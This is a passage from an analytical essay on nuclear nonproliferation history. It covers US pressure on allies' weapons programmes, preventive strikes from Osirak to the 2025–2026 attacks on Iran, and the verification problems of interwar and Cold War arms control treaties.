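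Taiwan started its programme in 1967, three years after China's first test. It bought a research reactor from Canada of the same model that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, published the American records of what followed:

| Date | What Washington found | What Taiwan promised or did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1976 | Secret efforts to acquire reprocessing technology | Promised to stop all reprocessing activities |
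| January to April 1977 | Suspicious work at its nuclear research institute | Agreed to redirect the research towards producing power |
| August to September 1978 | Signs of a secret enrichment programme | Declared that it had no intention of developing a nuclear device |
| Early 1988 | A new facility for handling spent fuel | Dismantled the facility and shut down the Canadian reactor |

Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained in 1978 that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The 1988 discovery came after Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the research institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, defected.

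In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller uses Taiwan to support his argument that sanctions stop a programme if the target believes the threat and depends heavily on the United States for trade, aid or military support. A 1976 law had cut off American aid to states that acquired enrichment technology outside international safeguards, and Miller thinks Taiwan gave in once it understood that Washington would enforce such penalties. In their reviews of the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) largely accept his case for sanctions. One of them, Julia Macdonald, adds that the major suppliers were tightening their export rules at the same time, which makes the effect of American policy hard to isolate.

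Lanoszka gives the credit to American intelligence, because Washington found another secret enrichment effort within about a year of the law taking effect. But Washington also needed a way to make Taiwan stop. It had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising Beijing, but in 1988 it could threaten to stop supplying heavy water for the reactor. The Taiwanese case therefore supports Miller better than Gerzhoy, because the United States had enough technological leverage to close a reactor even though it was visibly withdrawing as Taiwan's protector.

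### Israel, South Africa and Pakistan: limits after failure

Israel, South Africa and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons despite American objections. In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) argue that Washington tried to stop each country from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to prevent testing and other further steps. They reject the view that Washington simply let these countries build weapons.

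In 1963 Kennedy warned Israel that American support could suffer if he did not get reliable information about its reactor at Dimona. Israel then allowed American visits but controlled what the visitors saw. In 1968 Johnson agreed to sell Israel Phantom fighter aircraft without requiring it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although some of his officials wanted him to. By the time Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir in September 1969, Israel probably had a bomb. No full record of their private conversation is public, but historians generally infer that Israel agreed not to test or declare its weapons and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing it to sign the treaty. The American visits to Dimona ended that year.

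In South Africa, pressure had stopped a test in 1977 but not the production of bombs. Hal Brands, in Maddux's review forum, thinks American pressure helped keep the arsenal hidden until the government gave it up. President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle the bombs soon after taking office in 1989. He wanted to end his country's isolation, so outside pressure may have contributed to the decision. But the foreign threat was also changing as Cuban troops left Angola, and his government was preparing to negotiate the end of white rule.

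Pakistan is the clearest case of another goal taking priority over stopping the bomb's spread. In April 1979 Carter cut off most American aid to Pakistan because of its enrichment programme. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being", according to a record that Brands quotes.

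President Reagan then negotiated $3.2 billion in aid over six years, and Congress allowed an exception to the sanctions. In 1984 he asked Pakistan's ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent. Pakistan exceeded that limit, but the aid continued. A 1985 law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, did so until October 1990, when Bush refused and the aid stopped. Soviet forces had left Afghanistan the year before. Pakistan's programme had also advanced, which made certification harder to defend, but the timing strongly suggests that the war had protected Pakistan from sanctions.

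Scholars disagree about how much Washington conceded to these three states. *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, by Or Rabinowitz, describes informal deals in which Washington tolerated their programmes as long as they did not test. Her article with Miller gives more emphasis to Washington's attempts to stop them. Macdonald, writing in Maddux's forum, accepts that Washington did more than critics had thought but is not convinced that it treated valuable friends as harshly as others. She asks, for example, whether it would have made the sale of the Phantoms conditional on Israel signing the treaty if Israel had mattered less. The disagreement is partly about what counts as restraint. A ban on testing limits what neighbours can see and what weapon designers can learn, but it is much easier for a friend to accept than giving up the bomb.

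### An exemption for India

India was never an American ally in the Cold War, and its 1974 test had led to the suppliers' group. By the early 2000s Washington wanted closer ties with India, partly as a counterweight to China. Around that time, Miller and Scheinman argued in *Israel, India, and Pakistan* that the nonproliferation system needed to involve the three nuclear-armed states that had never joined the treaty.

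President George W. Bush went further with India, offering it civilian nuclear trade in 2005. On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Every member had to agree, and American diplomats pressed the reluctant ones hard. In return, India placed the civilian reactors it had selected under safeguards and repeated its voluntary pledge not to test, but it kept its weapons and the facilities that supplied them.

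The exemption brought more of India's reactors under inspection, but it also let India import uranium for them and save its own for weapons. Pakistan asked for equal treatment and did not get it, though China kept building power reactors there. Another state considering a bomb could conclude that penalties fade for a country that is important enough, although India had waited 34 years and had never broken a promise under the treaty.

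### What Ukraine gave up and what it was promised

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, along with the missiles and bombers to carry them. Its government gained control of the bases and the troops guarding them, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had missile factories, and its engineers might eventually have bypassed the codes. But it had no plants for producing fissile material or maintaining warheads, and its economy was collapsing. Russia and the United States both wanted the weapons removed.

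Ukraine agreed to transfer the warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, debt relief and American aid. On 5 December 1994, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to ask the Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. They did not promise to defend Ukraine themselves, and American negotiators had deliberately offered "assurances" rather than guarantees. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

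Ukraine did not give up a working nuclear arsenal. To get one, it would have had to take control of the warheads while both nuclear superpowers opposed it, and a preventive attack would have been most tempting during that period. The invasion has made Mearsheimer's 1993 argument that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia far more popular, but a different lesson is better supported, which is that a promise to respect a country's borders is a poor substitute for a bomb when nobody has to fight to uphold it.

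Western governments armed Ukraine but kept their own troops out of the war, partly because they feared Russia's nuclear weapons, which makes such weapons look useful. But the war has also given governments reasons to value alliances. Russia has not invaded a NATO member, and Finland and Sweden responded to the war by joining NATO, in 2023 and 2024 respectively, rather than by building bombs.

### South Korea and Europe reconsider

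Building a bomb has become a respectable subject in South Korea and non-nuclear Europe, though no government in either place has announced a weapons programme. Polls regularly find that about 70 per cent of South Koreans favour a national bomb. After President Yoon Suk-yeol raised the possibility in January 2023, Washington gave his government a larger role in discussing nuclear planning, and Seoul reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected a national weapon, but in November 2025 he won American support for nuclear-powered submarines and for a process leading towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The United States had spent decades keeping these technologies out of South Korea, and they would let a later president who wanted a bomb build one sooner.

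The European debate grew out of doubts about American protection under President Trump. In March 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered to discuss how France's weapons might protect its allies, and in July France and Britain agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should explore its nuclear options, while Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, preferred talks with France and Britain to building a German bomb. Poland and Germany are mainly looking for an additional protector, as the theory of guarantees predicts. But France and Britain have far fewer warheads than the United States, and their allies would face the same question of whether one country would risk its own cities for another.

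### What separated success from failure

The American record counts against the theory that great powers tolerate their friends' nuclear weapons. It fits Kroenig's power-projection theory better, since the United States opposed nuclear weapons even in states that depended on it. But Kroenig's theory does not explain why its efforts to stop them varied so much.

| State | American leverage | Competing American aims | Result |
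|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Troops and the NATO guarantee | Keeping a front-line ally loyal | No bomb; treaty signed in 1969 |
| South Korea | Reactor finance, foreign suppliers and troops | Few, until Carter's planned withdrawal | Weapons programme halted in the mid-1970s |
| Taiwan | Nuclear supplies, inspections and an informant | None; better relations with Beijing also required restraint | Work stopped repeatedly, finally in 1988 |
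| Israel | Arms sales and diplomatic support | Supporting Israel against Soviet-armed neighbours | Bomb by about 1967; no acknowledged test |
| South Africa | Reactor fuel, largely lost as leverage by 1979 | Limited | Six bombs, later dismantled |
| Pakistan | Aid | Supplying the Afghan resistance | Bomb by the late 1980s; tests in 1998 |

Competing aims explain much of the outcome, especially in Pakistan, but South Africa got the bomb without being an indispensable partner. Access to technology also mattered. Pakistan and South Korea had both ordered reprocessing plants from the same French company, and France eventually abandoned both sales under American pressure. South Korea's programme was at an early stage and had no ready alternative to the French plant. Pakistan had centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and it bought parts from companies across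 Europe. South Africa had its own uranium and its own enrichment process.

Washington therefore did best when it found a programme early, controlled supplies that the ally could not replace, and did not need the ally's help with something more urgent. All three conditions held in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, so these two cases cannot show which condition was essential.

It is also hard to tell whether a state gave in to pressure or changed its mind. Australia explored nuclear weapons in the 1960s and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1973, after the Labor Party came to power. Lanoszka finds little sign that American coercion was responsible, though a historian who knew only these dates might have credited Washington.

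An ally's behaviour after the pressure eases is better evidence. If only pressure stopped a programme, work should resume when the ally thinks nobody is looking, as it did in Taiwan, whereas if the leaders no longer want a bomb, work should not resume, as it has not in Australia. This test can still mislead, because a secret laboratory might mean either that the government had lied or that it did not fully control its scientists. Burr's documents show American officials worrying that some Taiwanese scientists remained keen on weapons work whatever their political leaders had promised.

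## Case evidence on attacking nuclear programmes

To stop an ally's nuclear programme, a government can threaten to withdraw troops, fuel or aid. It usually can't make such threats against an enemy, so it is quicker to consider bombing. Bombing destroys equipment, but it may also change how much the target's leaders want a weapon and how valuable other governments think having one is.

These effects can work against each other. Suppose a programme needs ten more years at its present pace and a raid destroys four years of work. If the leaders respond by doubling the pace, they finish the remaining fourteen years of work in seven, and get the bomb three years sooner than they would have without the raid.

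### Which programmes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Including the plans that governments shelved reduces the selection effect of studying only actual attacks, but doesn't remove it, because some plans may never have come to light.

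Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Several of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s.

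According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, a state is more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if it has fought the target before, if the target is highly autocratic, and if the two have divergent foreign policies. A later team re-ran the study's data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 (standard error 1.006), according to a record of reproductions. Chance alone would rarely produce an estimate that large, but re-running the code does not test whether the cases were coded correctly. All three conditions describe hostility, and the United States never bombed South Korea or Taiwan, though it threatened them with the loss of reactors and aid.

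More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps find no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Fear of retaliation may still matter in individual cases. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to bomb North Korea's plutonium facilities, but negotiated instead after its commanders warned that a war could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in South Korea.

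### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin ordered the raid against the advice of his intelligence chiefs, though the head of the armed forces supported it. In 2010 the heads of the armed forces and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, resisted Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's wish to prepare a strike on Iran. Neither episode fits Sagan's expectation that officers will favour preventive war more than civilians do.

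The raid destroyed the reactor, and France never rebuilt it. But the reactor may not have brought Iraq much closer to a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that the reactor was poorly equipped to produce plutonium. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would also have been able to notice misuse.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it, and Iraq began to pursue uranium enrichment at sites it did not declare to inspectors. Enrichment was harder and slower than using plutonium, and the programme was badly run, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

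Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, credits the attacks on Iraq and Syria with much longer delays than the technical damage explains. For Iraq, this counts the effect of a later war as an effect of the raid. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the American-led coalition that drove him out also ended his nuclear programme. Without that invasion, the secret programme might have succeeded within a few years.

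A better defence of the raid is that Saddam would have wanted a bomb anyway. He had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave him another reason to start a weapons programme when he did. If he would have started one without the raid, then the raid delayed him by forcing him onto the slower route. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is strong on when Saddam made the decision, but it cannot show what he would have decided if the reactor had survived.

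### The Syrian reactor, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials later identified it as a reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor. President George W. Bush had declined to order an American strike, partly because his analysts had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no sign of work on a weapon.

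Syria bulldozed the site and denied that it had ever held a reactor. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018. Its silence made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate, because he did not have to acknowledge a humiliation or a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's reactor is the best case for the use of force, because Syria is not known to have built another. Syria had relied on a foreign supplier for a single above-ground plant, so the strike left it with little from which to rebuild. But civil war broke out less than four years later and the government lost control of the area, so nobody can tell whether Assad had given up or just lacked the time to try again. Even INSS, which regards Israel's raids on Syria and Iraq as successes, warns that Israel's enemies have learned from them and built targets that are harder to destroy.

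### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Braut-Hegghammer wrote in a later opinion article that after an attack, the attacker can strike again, try to contain the target or change its government. The United States tried all three in Iraq.

American planners began the 1991 war with two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors from the IAEA and a UN commission later found more than twenty. The inspectors dismantled much that the bombers had missed, backed by UN Security Council sanctions that were to remain until Iraq disarmed. In the summer of 1991, Iraq also secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons, but kept few records that it could later use to prove this.

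Iraq had lied to the inspectors from the start, so they had good reason to doubt its claims. But Iraq also had reason to fear the inspectors, because proving that nothing was left would have meant opening palaces, security offices and military units, including those that protected Saddam. American intelligence used the UN commission's equipment to eavesdrop on his security services, as newspapers revealed in January 1999. In October 1998 Congress made his removal official American policy. That December, after the inspectors withdrew, American and British aircraft bombed his security organisations along with suspected weapons sites.

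This is the transparency–security trade-off, and Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples of it. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright also cast doubt on the promised reward by rejecting the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Saddam could therefore expect full openness to make him easier to kill and leave the sanctions in place. He also had a reason for his evasions besides fear of the inspectors. American investigators concluded, after interrogating him and his officials, that he wanted Iran to believe he might still have chemical and biological weapons.

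Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. By March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States and Britain invaded that month. Investigators later confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991. Debs and Monteiro's model allows for mistaken attacks of this kind.

Braut-Hegghammer judges that in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, air strikes were largely ineffective, containment crumbled and regime change proved disastrous. This is too harsh on containment if it is judged by whether Iraq rebuilt its nuclear programme. Iraq did not rebuild it during those twelve years, even though sanctions were leaking badly.

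### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz when an exile group exposed it in 2002. Sanctions, the killing of several scientists and a cyberattack that wrecked about a thousand centrifuges slowed the programme without stopping it. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit the programme in return for relief from sanctions.

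| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Reactor at Arak | Redesigned to produce much less plutonium | Permanent |

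American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors could also monitor centrifuge workshops and ask to visit undeclared sites.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The first objection is fair, since the agreement only delayed Iran's programme. But the deal failed because one US president could not bind the next, not because Iran cheated. The IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits.

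Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the extra inspection rules, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. It began enriching to 60 per cent that April. Uranium at that level has only two atoms of unwanted uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, so it has already undergone nearly all the enrichment needed to reach weapons grade.

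By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of this material, which by an IAEA measure would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's total stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg, about 49 times what the agreement allowed.

### The strikes of June 2025

In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though Israel claimed to have evidence of recent work on weapon components. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Within days, officials disagreed about how much the strikes had achieved.

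| Source | Date in 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment | 24 June | Delay of a few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Delay of many years |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | 25 June | Key sites destroyed; rebuilding would take years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June | Some enrichment possible again within months |
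| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | Delay of one to two years |

The estimates conflict partly because some concern rebuilding the enrichment industry, which would take years, while others concern turning surviving 60 per cent enriched uranium into material for a first bomb, which needs only a small hidden plant. Politics also influenced them, since Trump had already announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites.

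*Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (Murphy, 2025) reported that the attacks destroyed one of Iran's three enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the others. Iranian officials have said the damage stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

In February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was still intact, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). Iran may also have an enrichment plant that nobody outside the country has seen. It declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to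 Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

Waltz had warned that an attacker would have to keep striking or occupy the country. Eight months after the first strikes, satellite images showed unexplained work at the bombed sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day, 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks in Geneva. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump's stated aims went beyond the nuclear programme and included a change of government.

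The targets this time included more than nuclear sites. The IAEA identified damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. A ceasefire began in April, and on 17 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the conflict remained unresolved in December.

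Inspectors returned to Bushehr in the first days of June, but not to the bombed sites. Later that month Grossi said of inspections, "This is going to happen" (Bloomberg, *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that the supreme leader had not authorised talks, according to the Iranian state broadcaster (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

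Iran's reasons resemble Iraq's. In February it told the IAEA that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations" while threats continued. An accurate account of where the uranium is would also give attackers a list of targets. Trump said on 31 October that one or two targets remained, including an underground site at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. By 10 November Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency. A government secretly building a bomb would also refuse inspections, so the refusal alone does not show whether Iran is hiding a bomb programme or only protecting its sites from attack.

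On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The board had delayed this step since June 2025 to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure.

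Nobody outside Iran can therefore say how long the two rounds of attack have delayed an Iranian bomb. Murphy reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site, which is enough for at least four bombs by the agency's measure. The delay may be short if Iran can reach that material and has a working enrichment plant, but it could be years if the material is under rubble and the centrifuges are gone.

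### Whether Iran now wants a bomb

Talk in Tehran of building a bomb began before the attacks and has increased since. The Stimson Center's *Iranians Debate Whether It's Time to Develop Nuclear Weapons* quotes a 2024 warning that a threat to Iran's existence would force the country to "change our nuclear doctrine". By then, a former head of its atomic energy organisation had also compared the bomb to a car for which Iran had all the parts.

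In response to the strikes, a member of Iran's parliament introduced a bill in the spring of 2026 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Flatoff's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026). 刁 and 沙达提 report that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider withdrawal and to build the deterrent the country needs. Three days later a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

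Iran had not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty by early December. In September, a member of parliament's national security committee said that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian report. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a weapon, because even debating withdrawal could harm the country. If he is right, outsiders can learn little from the public debate, because leaders would encourage it if they wanted concessions but would do better to keep quiet if they had decided to build a bomb.

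The war also removed a possible restraint in Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Outsiders doubted how firmly the ruling bound him, but he had kept Iran from building a bomb for two decades. His son and successor, Mojtaba, may decide differently. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a target with advanced nuclear capabilities may intensify its efforts after an attack, and Iran is much more advanced than Iraq was in 1981. But Iraq had years to build in secret, and Iran would find secrecy harder because Israeli intelligence has repeatedly penetrated its government. An Iranian leader might therefore want a bomb more than before but hold back because he expects to be killed before it is finished.

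Fear of another attack may therefore keep Iran from building a bomb, even if the attacks have made having one more attractive. Euronews reported in November that the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack less likely for now. If the threat fades and Iran still does not build a bomb, that would be better evidence that its leaders do not want one than any of their statements so far.

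### What other governments may conclude

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how hard it is to tell how an attack on one state affects others. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion. Fear probably helped, but Libya had been seeking better relations with Washington for years, and in October 2003 Western governments had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran halted its organised weapons work in 2003, mainly because of international pressure. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, before the invasion, and later tested a bomb.

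In 2011 NATO air strikes helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear weapons programme. North Korea's government publicly cited his fate as a reason to keep its own nuclear weapons. It already had them, so his fate may have been more a justification for keeping them than the reason it did so.

Governments could draw two opposite lessons from the attacks on Iran. A government considering a bomb may conclude that enriching uranium close to weapons grade invites an attack. Or it may conclude that Iran's mistake was to stop before building a bomb, since nobody has bombed North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, and Iran's missile attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 have given it further reason to want protection. The pact fits Waltz's expectation that a threatened state will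 look for a nuclear protector if it can find one, but neither government has made clear whether the pact covers nuclear weapons. A state that had decided to build its own bomb would have strong reasons to hide the decision, so a few years without a known new weapons programme would not show that the attacks had discouraged anyone.

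## The record of arms control agreements between rivals

Governments deciding whether to build nuclear weapons also watch what the great powers do with theirs. When rival powers limit their arsenals, other states may have less to fear and less reason to think that an important country needs nuclear weapons. The rivals may also get used to working together against the spread of these weapons. A less generous view is that great powers sign only limits that preserve an advantage.

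### Effects on states outside the agreement

The evidence that limits on great-power arsenals reduce other states' demand for the bomb is weak. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, almost entirely through American and Soviet or Russian cuts. During that decline, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons openly and North Korea built its first bomb. Pakistan feared India, and American and Russian cuts did not weaken India. North Korea feared the United States, but it continued its nuclear weapons program after the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991.

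Norms are harder to test. When the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely in 1995, the nuclear powers promised to complete a ban on nuclear tests by the following year, so promises of restraint probably helped to win support. But supporting a treaty is not the same as giving up a weapon. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that North Korea's departure from the NPT did not lead many other states to seek nuclear weapons. If the norm was what held those states back, it evidently survived North Korea's defection, but most of them may simply not have wanted a bomb.

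Arms limits have also been neither necessary for cooperation against proliferation nor enough to preserve it. In late 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, but both superpowers kept supporting the NPT. In March 2024 Russia ended the UN panel on North Korean sanctions, even though the last treaty capping American and Russian arsenals had almost two years to run.

The evidence that powers seek an advantage is better, because officials recorded that aim in writing. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (limiting weapons that reward striking first) and advantage. He finds that governments usually pursue several at once, because officials who disagree about the aim can still support the same agreement.

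### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

Coe and Vaynman test their theory of monitoring on the negotiations after the First World War. The theory predicts arms limits where a state's own intelligence can detect cheating, or where inspections would reveal little else of military value.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of five powers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage in return for a promise that the United States would not fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Maurer notes that this arrangement gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia.

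The treaty had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where a spy or a journalist could see it. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. A builder could hide a small excess in tonnage but not a large one.

Armies and air forces were different because their men and machines were hard to tell apart from civilian ones. Conscription gave France large reserves of trained men who looked like civilians, and British officials regarded every German man of military age as a potential soldier. A factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Banning all motor vehicles and aircraft would have made violations obvious, but it would have done enormous damage to the powers' economies. Inspection was the practical alternative. Allied inspectors had already supervised German disarmament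 under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French admitted that this worked.

Britain nevertheless refused to admit inspectors. The Admiralty warned that some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", a shortage Britain could accept only while other countries did not know about it. Britain had promised in 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how little Britain had to fulfil it with. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. British officials recorded their fears in 1932 and 1933, while the World Disarmament Conference was still meeting, so Coe and Vaynman's evidence for the trade-off does not rest only on the conference's failure.

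Visibility only partly explains the naval treaties. Cruisers and submarines were also hard to build in secret, but the 1922 treaty did not limit their numbers. A conference in 1927 failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer large ones, and the London Naval Treaty did not settle the matter until 1930. Fearon's argument about bargaining explains this delay better than difficulty in monitoring does, since the two governments could see each other's ships.

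The limits held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though the powers continued to arm in other ways. In 1934 Japan's new government, which had wider ambitions and no longer accepted an inferior ratio, announced that it would leave the agreement, and the limits ended two years later.

### Counting missiles from space

After 1945, both superpowers thought serious limits would require inspections, and both feared inspections. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets.

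In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers, but the negotiations failed. Eight years later the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first such limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough to count missile silos and submarines without the other side's permission. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

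Satellites were probably necessary for the 1972 deal, but comparing it with the rejected 1964 proposal does not isolate their effect. In 1964 the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. The Soviet Union might have rejected it even with perfect satellites. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up and had more land-based launchers than the United States.

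SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. That fits the theory, because satellite images could show silos but not the warheads inside a missile. But the United States also led in missiles with several warheads and did not want to give up that lead. Both sides later added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement.

The companion treaty on anti-ballistic missiles shows that an arms limit may depend heavily on domestic politics. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird thought that American electronics would produce much better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build. But in August 1969 the Senate approved the first part of his system only because the vice president broke a tied vote. Laird and his deputy then backed a strict limit, since it would restrict the Soviet Union to the few defences that Congress would fund for the United States. When Congress seemed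 willing to fund more, they sought four American sites for each Soviet one. President Nixon judged that Moscow would never accept this, and in 1972 the two countries agreed on two sites each, later reduced to one.

Laird's side got a withdrawal clause and the freedom to continue research. The United States used the clause in 2002. Offensive realists see this as a strong power leaving an agreement once a limit denies it an advantage, although the limit had by then lasted thirty years.

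### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably verify this ban because the launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have allowed Soviet inspectors to visit plants that worked on stealth technology and radar.

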